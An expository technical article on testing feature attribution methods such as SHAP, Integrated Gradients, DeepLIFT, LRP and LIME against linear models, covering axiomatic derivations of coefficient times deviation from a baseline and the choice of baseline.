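# Testing feature attribution methods against linear models: coefficient times deviation from a baseline

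## Feature attribution and the linear model

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. The model takes in a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a number. An attribution method then assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to that result. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) counted 24 distinct algorithms in just one family of these methods.

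Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) gave an early example using passengers on the Titanic. With no other information, a passenger's chance of survival was 32%. For an adult woman in third class, the model predicted 67%. The attribution divides the difference of 35 percentage points among her features. Being female raised the prediction by more than 35 points, but this was partly offset by travelling third class and, slightly, by being an adult.

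It is hard to know whether feature attributions are correct. One way to test a method is to run it on a linear model, the simplest kind of model, where the correct attributions should be easiest to identify. Identifying them is still harder than it looks, and an example with three features shows most of the difficulties.

### Local and global importance

The Titanic numbers are local because they concern one passenger. Statisticians have mostly worked on global importance scores, which describe the model as a whole. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, defines global importance as each variable's contribution to the model's fit to the data, for instance its share of the variance that the model explains.

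A feature's overall importance to a model can differ from its contribution to a particular prediction. Income may be the most important feature in a lending model and still contribute nothing to the score of an applicant whose income is exactly average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2018) point out in *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model* that a global score ranks the features but doesn't show how they influenced a particular prediction.

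Papers differ somewhat in how they use "local" and "global". *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls an attribution "local" if it describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, and "global" if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, which is a reference input used for comparison. In the more usual sense, which Chen and colleagues follow, both kinds are local when they explain a single prediction.

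### Why most models have no answer key

An attribution can look wrong because of a fault in the method or in the model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two. In one of their pictures, a cabbage butterfly sits on a leaf, and their method gave credit to pixels on both. The model may well have learned to use the leaf as a clue. If so, the attribution is correct, and scoring attributions by whether they fall on the labelled object would wrongly count it as an error.

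Even when the model is fully known, the right attribution can be unclear if features interact, because there is more than one sensible way to divide their joint effect. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, rises from 0 to 1 when its inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues' method attributes the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number and so determines the output. A rival method from the economics of cost sharing attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

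A linear model has no interactions. It has the form

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where b is a constant, the intercept, and each feature xᵢ has its own coefficient wᵢ. Raising a feature by one unit changes the output by wᵢ, whatever the other features are. There is no joint effect to split, and anyone can read the coefficients straight off the model. So it seems that here, at least, an attribution method can be right or wrong.

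### Three answers for one prediction

Consider a model with three features:

f(x) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0·x₃

The input x = (3, 1, 2) gives a prediction of 1 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 10, and the baseline x′ = (1, 2, 0) gives a prediction of 1 + 2 + 6 + 0 = 9. There are at least three reasonable ways to define each feature's contribution.

| Feature | Coefficient, wᵢ | Coefficient times value, wᵢxᵢ | Coefficient times deviation, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) |
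|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The three measures differ on nearly everything except x₃. The coefficients rank x₂ as the most important feature. Coefficient times value makes x₁ twice as important as x₂. Coefficient times deviation gives x₂ a negative contribution to the prediction.

A linear model's coefficients give the change in its output when a feature goes up by one unit. They are the same for every input, so they describe the model globally, but their sizes depend on the units of the features. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, shows why this makes them hard to compare. In his example, a researcher finds that each apple a person eats per week is associated with 1.5 fewer visits to the doctor per year, and each orange with 0.25 fewer. Apples look better per piece, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange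 5 cents, a dollar's worth of apples is associated with three fewer visits and a dollar's worth of oranges with five fewer. A third variable, the patient's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10, has a coefficient of 2. Apples and points of opinion have no common unit, and King argues that no meaningful comparison between them exists.

A common remedy is to standardise the features by measuring each one in standard deviations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, accept the coefficients as global importance if the features are standardised. King does not, and gives an example in which three data points produce a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth point, far out on the same regression line, leaves the ordinary coefficient unchanged but nearly doubles the standardised one, although only the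 spread of the data has changed. Whether that is a defect depends on whether "importance" should include how much a feature varies, but it means that a standardised coefficient describes the dataset as well as the model.

Coefficient times value comes closer to explaining one prediction than the coefficient alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models. The products can differ greatly from the coefficients. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second coefficient is much larger, but for someone with 50,000 in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 52,500 to the predicted total and the second 10,000.

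The products in the table sum to 9, which is the prediction of 10 minus the intercept of 1. (The baseline prediction is also 9, but this is a coincidence.) The intercept is the model's output when every feature is zero, so coefficient times value compares the input with an input of all zeros. Chen and colleagues call this an implicit assumption that the attribution "hides within it".

The assumption matters because the zero point of a scale is often arbitrary. Suppose the person who collected the data had recorded u = x₂ − 2 instead of x₂, much as one might record a temperature in Celsius instead of kelvins. The same model is now 7 + 2x₁ + 3u, the same input has u = −1, and the prediction is still 10. But coefficient times value for this feature has gone from 3 to −3, even though the case and the model are the same.

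Relabelling the feature doesn't change its coefficient times deviation. The baseline value of 2 becomes 0 on the new scale, and 3 × (−1 − 0) is −3, the same as 3 × (1 − 2) on the old one. Changing a feature's units has no effect either, because multiplying the feature by a constant divides its coefficient by the same constant. Each attribution is in the units of the prediction, and the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, 10 − 9 = 1. This prediction is 10 when the baseline's is 9 because x₁ added 4 and x₂ took away 3.

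The drawback is that the comparison is now explicit, and someone has to choose the baseline. Suppose the feature x₂ has the value 1 and a coefficient of 3. It contributes 3 against a baseline value of 0, nothing against 1, and −3 against 2, so whether x₂ helped depends on the baseline. Everyday judgments can depend on a comparison in the same way. A salary of $60,000 counts in favour of a loan applicant compared with someone earning $40,000, but against the same applicant compared with someone earning $90,000.

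A method that returns (2, 3, 0) on this example may be correctly computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Coefficient times deviation is the reference value for methods meant to explain a prediction relative to a baseline.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is older than the methods that people now test with it. In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko write the contribution of a feature in a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where βᵢ is the coefficient and E[Xᵢ] is the feature's average, and call it the feature's "situational importance". It is what the feature contributes at its actual value minus what it contributes on average. Their example is f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the two contributions are 1 and −1. They cancel, so the prediction equals the average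 prediction, 4, and a person who saw only the output might think there was nothing to explain.

They credit the term "situational importance" to the political scientist Christopher Achen's 1982 handbook *Interpreting and Using Regression*. But *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) cites the same book for "level importance", the coefficient times the feature's average, which doesn't depend on the individual case. Level importance plus situational importance equals the coefficient times the feature's value. If the baseline in the running example is the average of the data, the 6 for x₁ splits into a level importance of 2 and a situational importance of 4, and the 3 for x₂ splits into 6 and −3.

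People had long calculated closely related sums on paper, especially in medicine. A nomogram is a chart for calculating a formula by hand. In the type that Štrumbelj and Kononenko discuss in their 2018 chapter, the reader looks up points for each feature, adds them, and converts the total into a probability. On their chart for the Titanic, an adult man in first class gets −0.6, −0.05 and 1.25 points, about 0.6 in all, which converts to a 45% chance of survival. This method works for any additive model, meaning one in which each feature has its own term, linear or not.

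To go beyond additive models, earlier researchers had tried measuring a feature's contribution as the prediction minus the average prediction when that feature is unknown. For a linear model, this difference is exactly the feature's situational importance. The method fails on the function "x₁ or x₂", which is 1 if either input is 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is still 1 if either one is unknown, so both features get zero and the output of 1 is left unexplained.

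Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), was to consider every subset of features that might be unknown, using methods from coalitional game theory. The result is the Shapley value, a feature's average added contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. On an additive model, this more elaborate method still gives the same answer as the older method. They presented this agreement as a point in its favour in their 2013 paper, which is already the idea behind the linear test.

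Two 2017 papers brought the formula into wide use. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a framework for attributions that uses Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, they derive wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. They mistakenly give the intercept b as the starting value to which the attributions are added, which is correct only when the terms wᵢE[xᵢ] sum to zero. In the running example, with the baseline as the average, adding the attributions to the intercept gives 1 + 1 = 2, but the prediction is 10, so the starting value must be 9. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies each feature's deviation from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In a linear model the gradient is wᵢ everywhere,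 so this gives the same formula, with a baseline the user chooses instead of the average.

### The feature that the model ignores

So far x₃ has been the easy case, because its coefficient is zero and all three columns of the table agree on it. But Lundberg and Lee's result assumes that the features are independent, and real features seldom are. Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, as height and weight do, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. Knowing one then helps in guessing the other.

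Suppose x₃ is positively correlated with x₂. Someone who learns that x₃ is unusually high before seeing x₂ should raise their guess about x₂, and therefore about the prediction. But changing x₃ while leaving x₂ alone would not change the model's output. This leaves open whether x₃ contributed to the prediction.

Statisticians had met the same problem with global importance. According to Grömping, there is a simple and unique answer when the features are uncorrelated. Each feature then accounts for a share of the outcome's variance equal to its squared coefficient times its own variance. If x₁ has a variance of 4 and x₂ a variance of 1, their shares in the running example are 16 and 9. Correlated features account for part of the variance jointly, and experts disagree about how to divide that part. The statistician Barry Feldman held that a feature with a zero coefficient should always get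 a zero share. Grömping thinks this is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict, but much less so for someone looking for causes. A feature may influence the outcome entirely through two others. Its coefficient is then zero in a regression that includes those two, even though changing the feature in the world would change the outcome. The same regression equation can also arise when the feature has no effect at all, so one cannot tell from the coefficients alone which causal story is true.

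The local version of the dispute concerns the x₃ row of the table. Chen and colleagues describe one common type of Shapley attribution that spreads credit among correlated features, including ones the model does not use, and another that ignores the correlation when it fills in unknown features. With the data averages as the baseline, the second type gives x₃ exactly 0. The first generally gives it a nonzero value, so the entries for the features the model uses must also change to keep the total at 1.

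## Deriving the reference values from axioms

Besides having practical advantages, coefficient times deviation can be derived from axioms, which are general requirements for an attribution method. Researchers have shown that on a linear model, only these values meet the axioms.

### The axioms

Let Aᵢ(f, x, x′) be the attribution to feature i when model f makes a prediction for input x and the baseline is x′. Without the subscript, A is the whole list. Sundararajan and colleagues use all six of these axioms in their case for Integrated Gradients:

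| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ Aᵢ(f, x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Dummy | If f does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ(f, x, x′) = 0 |
| Linearity | A(αf + βg, x, x′) = αA(f, x, x′) + βA(g, x, x′), for any models f and g and any numbers α and β |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes the output of f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0 |
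| Implementation invariance | If f and g give the same output for every input, then A(f, x, x′) = A(g, x, x′) |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of −3 means that the feature lowered the output by 3 compared with the baseline, and all the attributions add up to the entire change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data.

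The axiom about what the attributions sum to needs a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that no method can satisfy the dummy axiom and also make its attributions sum to the prediction itself. For example, a model that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom requires every attribution to be 0, and the attributions then sum to 0 instead of 5.

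The dummy axiom rests on the idea that a feature with no effect on the output should get neither credit nor blame, although critics dispute this when features are correlated. Linearity requires attributions to combine in the same way as the models. If a lender averages the scores of two models, the attributions for the average should be the average of the two models' attributions. Symmetry requires equal attributions for features that play the same role and have the same values, because there is no reason to treat them differently.

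Sensitivity rules out the plain gradient, as the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows. ReLU, which is common in neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies sensitivity, which is true of methods like theirs, because they give zero to any feature that keeps its baseline value. Completeness alone would allow a method to credit the whole change to a feature that hasn't changed.

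The case for implementation invariance is that one function can have many implementations. Training a network twice may produce two different sets of weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd for an applicant's income to count for more under one set than under the other.

### Three axioms and one answer

Completeness alone does not determine the reference values. In the running example, the prediction is 10 and the baseline's prediction is 9, so completeness requires only that the three attributions sum to 1. The reference values (4, −3, 0) do, but so do (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (100, −99, 0). With two or more features, infinitely many lists satisfy completeness, because adding numbers that sum to zero to one such list gives another.

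The dummy and linearity axioms remove this freedom. Take a linear model f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ and treat it as a weighted sum of very simple models. One is a constant model that always outputs 1, and it has weight b. The others each output a single feature, eᵢ(x) = xᵢ, and have weights wᵢ. The proof then takes three steps:

1. By linearity, the attributions for f are b times those for the constant model, plus wᵢ times those for each eᵢ.
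2. By the dummy axiom, the constant model gives every feature 0, and eᵢ gives 0 to every feature except i.
3. By completeness, the attributions for eᵢ sum to xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Only feature i can receive any of this, so it receives all of it.

Feature i's attribution for the whole model is therefore wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In the running example, the term 2x₁ rises from 2 to 6, so x₁ gets an attribution of 4. The term 3x₂ falls from 6 to 3, so x₂ gets −3.

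The proof needs all three axioms:

- Without completeness, the coefficients (2, 3, 0) would qualify.
- Without the dummy axiom, a method could split the total equally and give each feature 1/3, including x₃.
- Without linearity, a method could split the total equally among the features that the model uses, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). This credits x₂ with raising the prediction when it lowered it. It violates linearity because the same method gives x₁ 4 for the term 2x₁ alone and −3 to x₂ for the term 3x₂ alone, and these don't add up to 1/2 each.

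The derivation doesn't need symmetry, and a stronger version of symmetry would contradict the three axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider such a version, which requires equal attributions for interchangeable features even when their values differ. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), both attributions would have to be 2, but the three axioms give 1 and 3.

Part of the argument also applies to nonlinear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model depends on a single feature through any function g, completeness and the dummy axiom are enough to determine that feature's attribution, g(xᵢ) − g(x′ᵢ). Adding the linearity axiom extends the result to every additive model, including those behind medical nomograms.

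### SHAP's properties

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from other properties. SHAP treats each feature as either present, with its actual value, or absent. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so the absent features need substitute values. The simplest choice is to use their baseline values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), calls the resulting v the single-reference value function.

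The three properties are:

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, where φᵢ is feature i's attribution and φ₀ = v(∅) is the output with every feature absent. With a fixed baseline, this is completeness with the starting value written out: 10 = 9 + 4 − 3 + 0.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input gets 0. This differs from the dummy axiom, which concerns features that the model doesn't use.
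- Consistency: suppose a new model replaces the old one, and feature i now adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present. Then its attribution must not fall.

The three properties single out the Shapley value only if symmetry is also required, as van Batenburg (2025) shows in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that the three properties were enough and dismissed symmetry as redundant. The counterexample is a method that removes features in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in output. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. The fixed-order method also has all three properties, but it gives 2 to the feature it removes first and 1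 to the other.

The fixed-order method gives the reference values on linear models, but a simpler counterexample does not. When all the features are present, it adds 1 to the Shapley value of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. The sum stays the same, and a change of model changes each attribution by the same amount as the Shapley value, so local accuracy and consistency still hold. In the running example, the result is (5, −4, 0).

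Adding symmetry to local accuracy and consistency determines the attributions in a linear model with a fixed baseline. In a constant model, no feature adds anything, so symmetry gives every feature the same attribution, and local accuracy makes it 0. By consistency, a feature's attribution depends only on what it adds to each set of other features. In the linear model, feature i always adds wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so its attribution is the same as in a model with only that term. In that one-term model, the other features add nothing and get 0, as in the constant model, so local accuracy gives feature i the full wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

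### How each method reaches the reference value

Four common methods have one-line definitions. In the Shapley formula, n is the number of features and s is the number of features in the set S.

| Method | Attribution to feature i |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ) |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα |
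| Shapley value with a fixed baseline | Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all sets S without i |

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to feature i is always wᵢ, so gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ, the reference value for a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) because the constant gradient comes out of the integral. Occlusion gives the same result because subtracting the output with feature i set to its baseline from the original output cancels every other term.

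The Shapley value averages over many comparisons, but in a linear model they all give the same result. In the running example, revealing x₂ first takes the output from 9 to 6, and revealing it after x₁ takes the output from 13 to 10. The change is −3 either way, and since the weights in the formula sum to 1, the average is also −3.

Lundberg and Lee's derivation for linear models averages over the data for the absent features instead of using a fixed baseline. If the features are independent, this average does not need to be conditioned on the known features. A linear model's average output equals its output at the average input, so their v(S) is the same as with a fixed baseline of feature averages, and the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

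DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are methods for neural networks. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Both methods start at the output and pass an amount back through the units, layer by layer, until it reaches the features. A linear model is a single unit without the nonlinear function.

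DeepLIFT divides f(x) − f(x′) in proportion to how much each term changed. In the running example, the difference is 1 and the terms changed by 4, −3 and 0. These changes sum to 1, so the attributions are 4, −3 and 0, which are the reference values. LRP divides the whole output, 10, in proportion to the terms themselves, which are 6, 3 and 0 for the features and 1 for the bias. These terms sum to 10, so the features' attributions are 6, 3 and 0, which are the reference values for a zero baseline, and the remaining 1 is assigned to the bias.

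LRP's attributions depend on the details of its rule. If the rule gave the bias no share, x₁ would get 6.67 and x₂ 3.33. ε-LRP, the variant that Ancona and colleagues analyse, also adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. With ε = 0.1, x₁ gets 5.94 instead of 6, and a strict test would have to allow for that difference.

Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for linear models with any number of layers. On the backward pass through a nonlinear function, gradient times input multiplies by the function's slope, LRP by the function's output divided by its input, and DeepLIFT by the change in output divided by the change in input. In a linear model, the function returns its input, so all three factors are 1 and each method multiplies the same weights. With a zero baseline, these three methods all give wᵢxᵢ, as do Integrated Gradients and occlusion.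 In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) compared attribution methods only on nonlinear models because they expected most of the methods to give the same results on linear ones.

The proof covers models built entirely from linear parts. It doesn't cover every network whose output happens to be linear, because DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. Take these two networks:

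ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. But at the input (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. Subtracting the right-hand network from the left-hand one gives a network that always outputs 0, yet DeepLIFT assigns −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. Adding this network to a linear model would leave the model's output unchanged and make DeepLIFT's attributions wrong.

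### Why LIME can differ

LIME, another popular method, creates many variants of the input with some features present and others absent. It runs the model on each variant and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input. The regression coefficients are the attributions.

If the model is linear and absent features take their baseline values, its output for a variant is f(x′) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. An ordinary regression on enough variants would recover the reference values exactly, however the variants were weighted. But LIME also penalises complex explanations, which can move the coefficients away from the best fit. Suppose a model has one feature with a reference value of 4, the variants containing it have a total weight of 3, and the penalty is the square of the coefficient φ.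 With the intercept held at the baseline prediction, LIME minimises 3(4 − φ)² + φ², which gives φ = 3.

Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual penalty and weights are heuristic choices. They prove that the same kind of regression gives the Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses a particular set of weights, and they base their Kernel SHAP method on this result. The regression must also code the features as 0s and 1s, because a regression on their original values would estimate the coefficients wᵢ instead.

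### Is the argument circular?

Sundararajan and colleagues began with practitioners' habit of inspecting coefficient times value. They took the gradient as the network's counterpart of the coefficient, and only then used the sensitivity axiom to show where the product of gradient and value goes wrong. Štrumbelj and Kononenko likewise counted agreement with the older formula in the Shapley value's favour. So the proof justifies the linear answer using axioms that were supported partly by that same answer.

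Others assume the linear answer, but they don't all assume the same one, which suggests that it isn't obvious. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) adopt a "linear agreement" axiom, under which a feature's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. They derive a measure that averages the gradient over a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs lie evenly along the line from the baseline to the input, this is Integrated Gradients without the multiplication by the deviation. In the running example it gives (2, 3, 0) instead of (4, −3, 0). Taimeskhanov and Garreau list a version of the axiom for global importance that requires the squared coefficient, which would be (4, 9, 0).

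The proof is valid, but for a model that outputs a single feature, completeness and the dummy axiom together are almost the same as the conclusion, even though none of the axioms refers to coefficients or deviations. Someone who thinks the coefficients are the right attributions will reject completeness, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

The reference values have a better defence that doesn't need axioms. Anyone who can run a linear model can change feature i from its baseline value to its actual value and see the output change by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), whatever the other features are. The reference value is therefore the correct answer to the question of how much that change affects the output. The coefficient is the correct answer to a different question, which can also be checked: how much a one-unit increase would affect the output. Neither the check nor the axioms determines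 which question a user should ask, though a loan applicant who wants to know why their score is lower than average is clearly asking about a difference from a baseline.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity by construction, so it must give the reference values on a linear model. If an implementation gives these values, that is evidence that the code is correct, but because of the circularity it is not evidence for the axioms.

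### Adding axioms

The three axioms determine the attributions for linear models but not for nonlinear ones. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that only path methods satisfy these axioms and implementation invariance. A path method follows a path from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect on the output along it. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, and they claimed that it is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

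According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, earlier papers, including one of their own, found counterexamples to both claims. One kind of path method follows the straight line when two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, and takes another route otherwise. It satisfies the symmetry axiom, which applies only in the first case, but it isn't Integrated Gradients.

To repair the argument, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom and the original three are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. This family includes Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which averages over the n! paths that switch one feature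 at a time. A linear model has the same gradient along every path, so every method in the family gives the reference values.

They single out Integrated Gradients in four ways:

- It is the only method that uses a single such route and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, which means that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions alone.
- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for dividing profits among investors than for explaining a model.
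- For smooth models, it is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. This last axiom says that if one model rises at least as steeply in feature i as another does in feature j, everywhere between baseline and input, feature i must get at least as much per unit of deviation.
- For smooth models, it is the only method that divides a product of powers of deviations in proportion to the exponents and extends this continuously to other functions.

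Symmetric monotonicity uses the reference values of linear models to bound attributions in nonlinear ones. For example, if a model's slope in some feature always lies between 1 and 3, and the feature deviates from its baseline by 2, its attribution must lie between 2 and 6, the reference values for linear models with slopes 1 and 3.

Under the rule about exponents, Integrated Gradients can differ greatly from the Shapley value. For (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), with both deviations equal to 2, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the total to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive here, but they doubt that any single method is best and treat the extra axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is suitable. Other axioms would favour other methods. For example, *ESENSC* (2026) derives an alternative to SHAP from axioms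 that include information parsimony, which the Shapley value violates when there are four or more features.

### Removing axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the original three axioms are already too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that satisfies them gives the gradient at some chosen point times the deviation from the baseline, plus a remainder. For inputs between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how sensitive the method is to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and the method gives exactly the reference values.

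For other models, the theorem does not fully support their complaint. The bound grows with the number of features, and at 1,000 features it is 500LM, which allows large disagreements. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the three axioms but divide the product above very differently.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity, along with a requirement that similar models get similar attributions. They start from functions that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. The attributions chosen for these functions determine those for any continuous model, because sums of these functions can approximate it as closely as one likes. One choice gives wᵢ on a linear model, and another gives wᵢxᵢ.

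This confirms that linearity alone doesn't determine the attribution for a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau picked the box attributions that would produce those two answers, so the result isn't evidence for either. The same framework can also produce wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), if feature i gets a credit of 1 for any box that contains the input, minus 1 for any box that contains the input with feature i moved to its baseline value. Applied to a whole model, this rule is occlusion. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try two different attributions for the same rectangle, even though boxes are supposed to be simple enough for people to be confident about the right one.

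Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This fairly describes the choice between wᵢ, wᵢxᵢ and wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). But once someone accepts completeness, dummy and linearity and chooses a baseline, any result other than wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) on a linear model is an error.

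## Choosing the baseline

The axioms determine a linear model's attributions only for a given baseline, and they don't specify which baseline to use. Four options are common for tabular data. The table applies them to the running example, f(x) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0·x₃ at the input (3, 1, 2), where the prediction is 10. It assumes a data average of (1, 2, 0).

| Baseline | Question about the prediction | Baseline output | Attributions |
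|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why does it differ from the output when every feature is 0? | 1 | (6, 3, 0) |
| Mean | Why does it differ from the output for the average input? | 9 | (4, −3, 0) |
| A chosen case, here (3, 2, 0) | Why does it differ from the output for this case? | 13 | (0, −3, 0) |
| Background data | Why does it differ from the average output for this group? | 9 | (4, −3, 0) |

All four rows satisfy completeness. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-value benchmarks, tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice of baseline has to depend on the question being asked.

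### What zero means

An all-zeros baseline needs no data, and it makes sense when zero means absence, as in a count of missed loan payments. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, describe it as the standard practice. But zero can also be an arbitrary label. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, give the example of a categorical feature coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is one of the categories.

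Changing the units causes the same problem. Suppose a shop predicts its ice cream sales as 20 + 1.8C, where C is the temperature in Celsius. Since F = 1.8C + 32, the same model in Fahrenheit is F − 12. On a day at 25 °C, or 77 °F, both versions predict 65 sales.

| Scale | Attribution with a zero baseline | Attribution with a mean baseline (15 °C or 59 °F) |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 1.8 × (25 − 0) = 45 | 1.8 × (25 − 15) = 18 |
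| Fahrenheit | 1 × (77 − 0) = 77 | 1 × (77 − 59) = 18 |

Both zero-baseline results are calculated correctly. The prediction is 45 above the one for 0 °C and 77 above the one for 0 °F, which is about −18 °C. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also uses temperature to illustrate affine scale invariance, and its version of the axiom converts the baseline along with the feature. Converting the data but leaving the baseline at zero changes the temperature used as the baseline. Using the mean as the baseline avoids this problem because the mean of the converted data equals the converted mean.

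Chen and colleagues show the same effect with a categorical feature, gender, in a linear model that also uses height and weight. With an all-zeros baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, as if being male made no difference. If male is coded as 1, the attribution is −10, although the model makes the same predictions. With a mean baseline, the coding doesn't matter. If half the people in the data are men, the attribution is −5 either way: 10 × (0 − 0.5) when male is 0 and −10 × (1 − 0.5) when male is 1.

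Izzo and colleagues note that the zero and mean baselines are the same when the features are standardised, because every feature then has a mean of zero. A tester who enters zeros may therefore be using the mean without realising it. An intercept close to the average outcome is one sign of this. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression with an intercept of 154.15, close to the average in the data.

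The mean has drawbacks too. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a 0/1 gender variable gives a baseline person who is half female and half male, unlike anyone in the data. The problem is worse for categories with more than two values and no natural order. An unrealistic baseline hardly matters for a linear model, but a nonlinear model may behave unpredictably at a point unlike anything in its training data.

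### One case or many

A chosen case suits a question about a particular comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi consider someone whose loan application was rejected. An explanation is probably more useful to this person if it covers things they can change, such as getting a high school diploma, and leaves out their age. The lender can leave out age by giving the baseline the applicant's own age. In the first table, the chosen case and the input both have x₁ = 3, so x₂ gets the whole difference of −3. The disadvantage is that someone has to pick the case, and readers have to keep it in mind.

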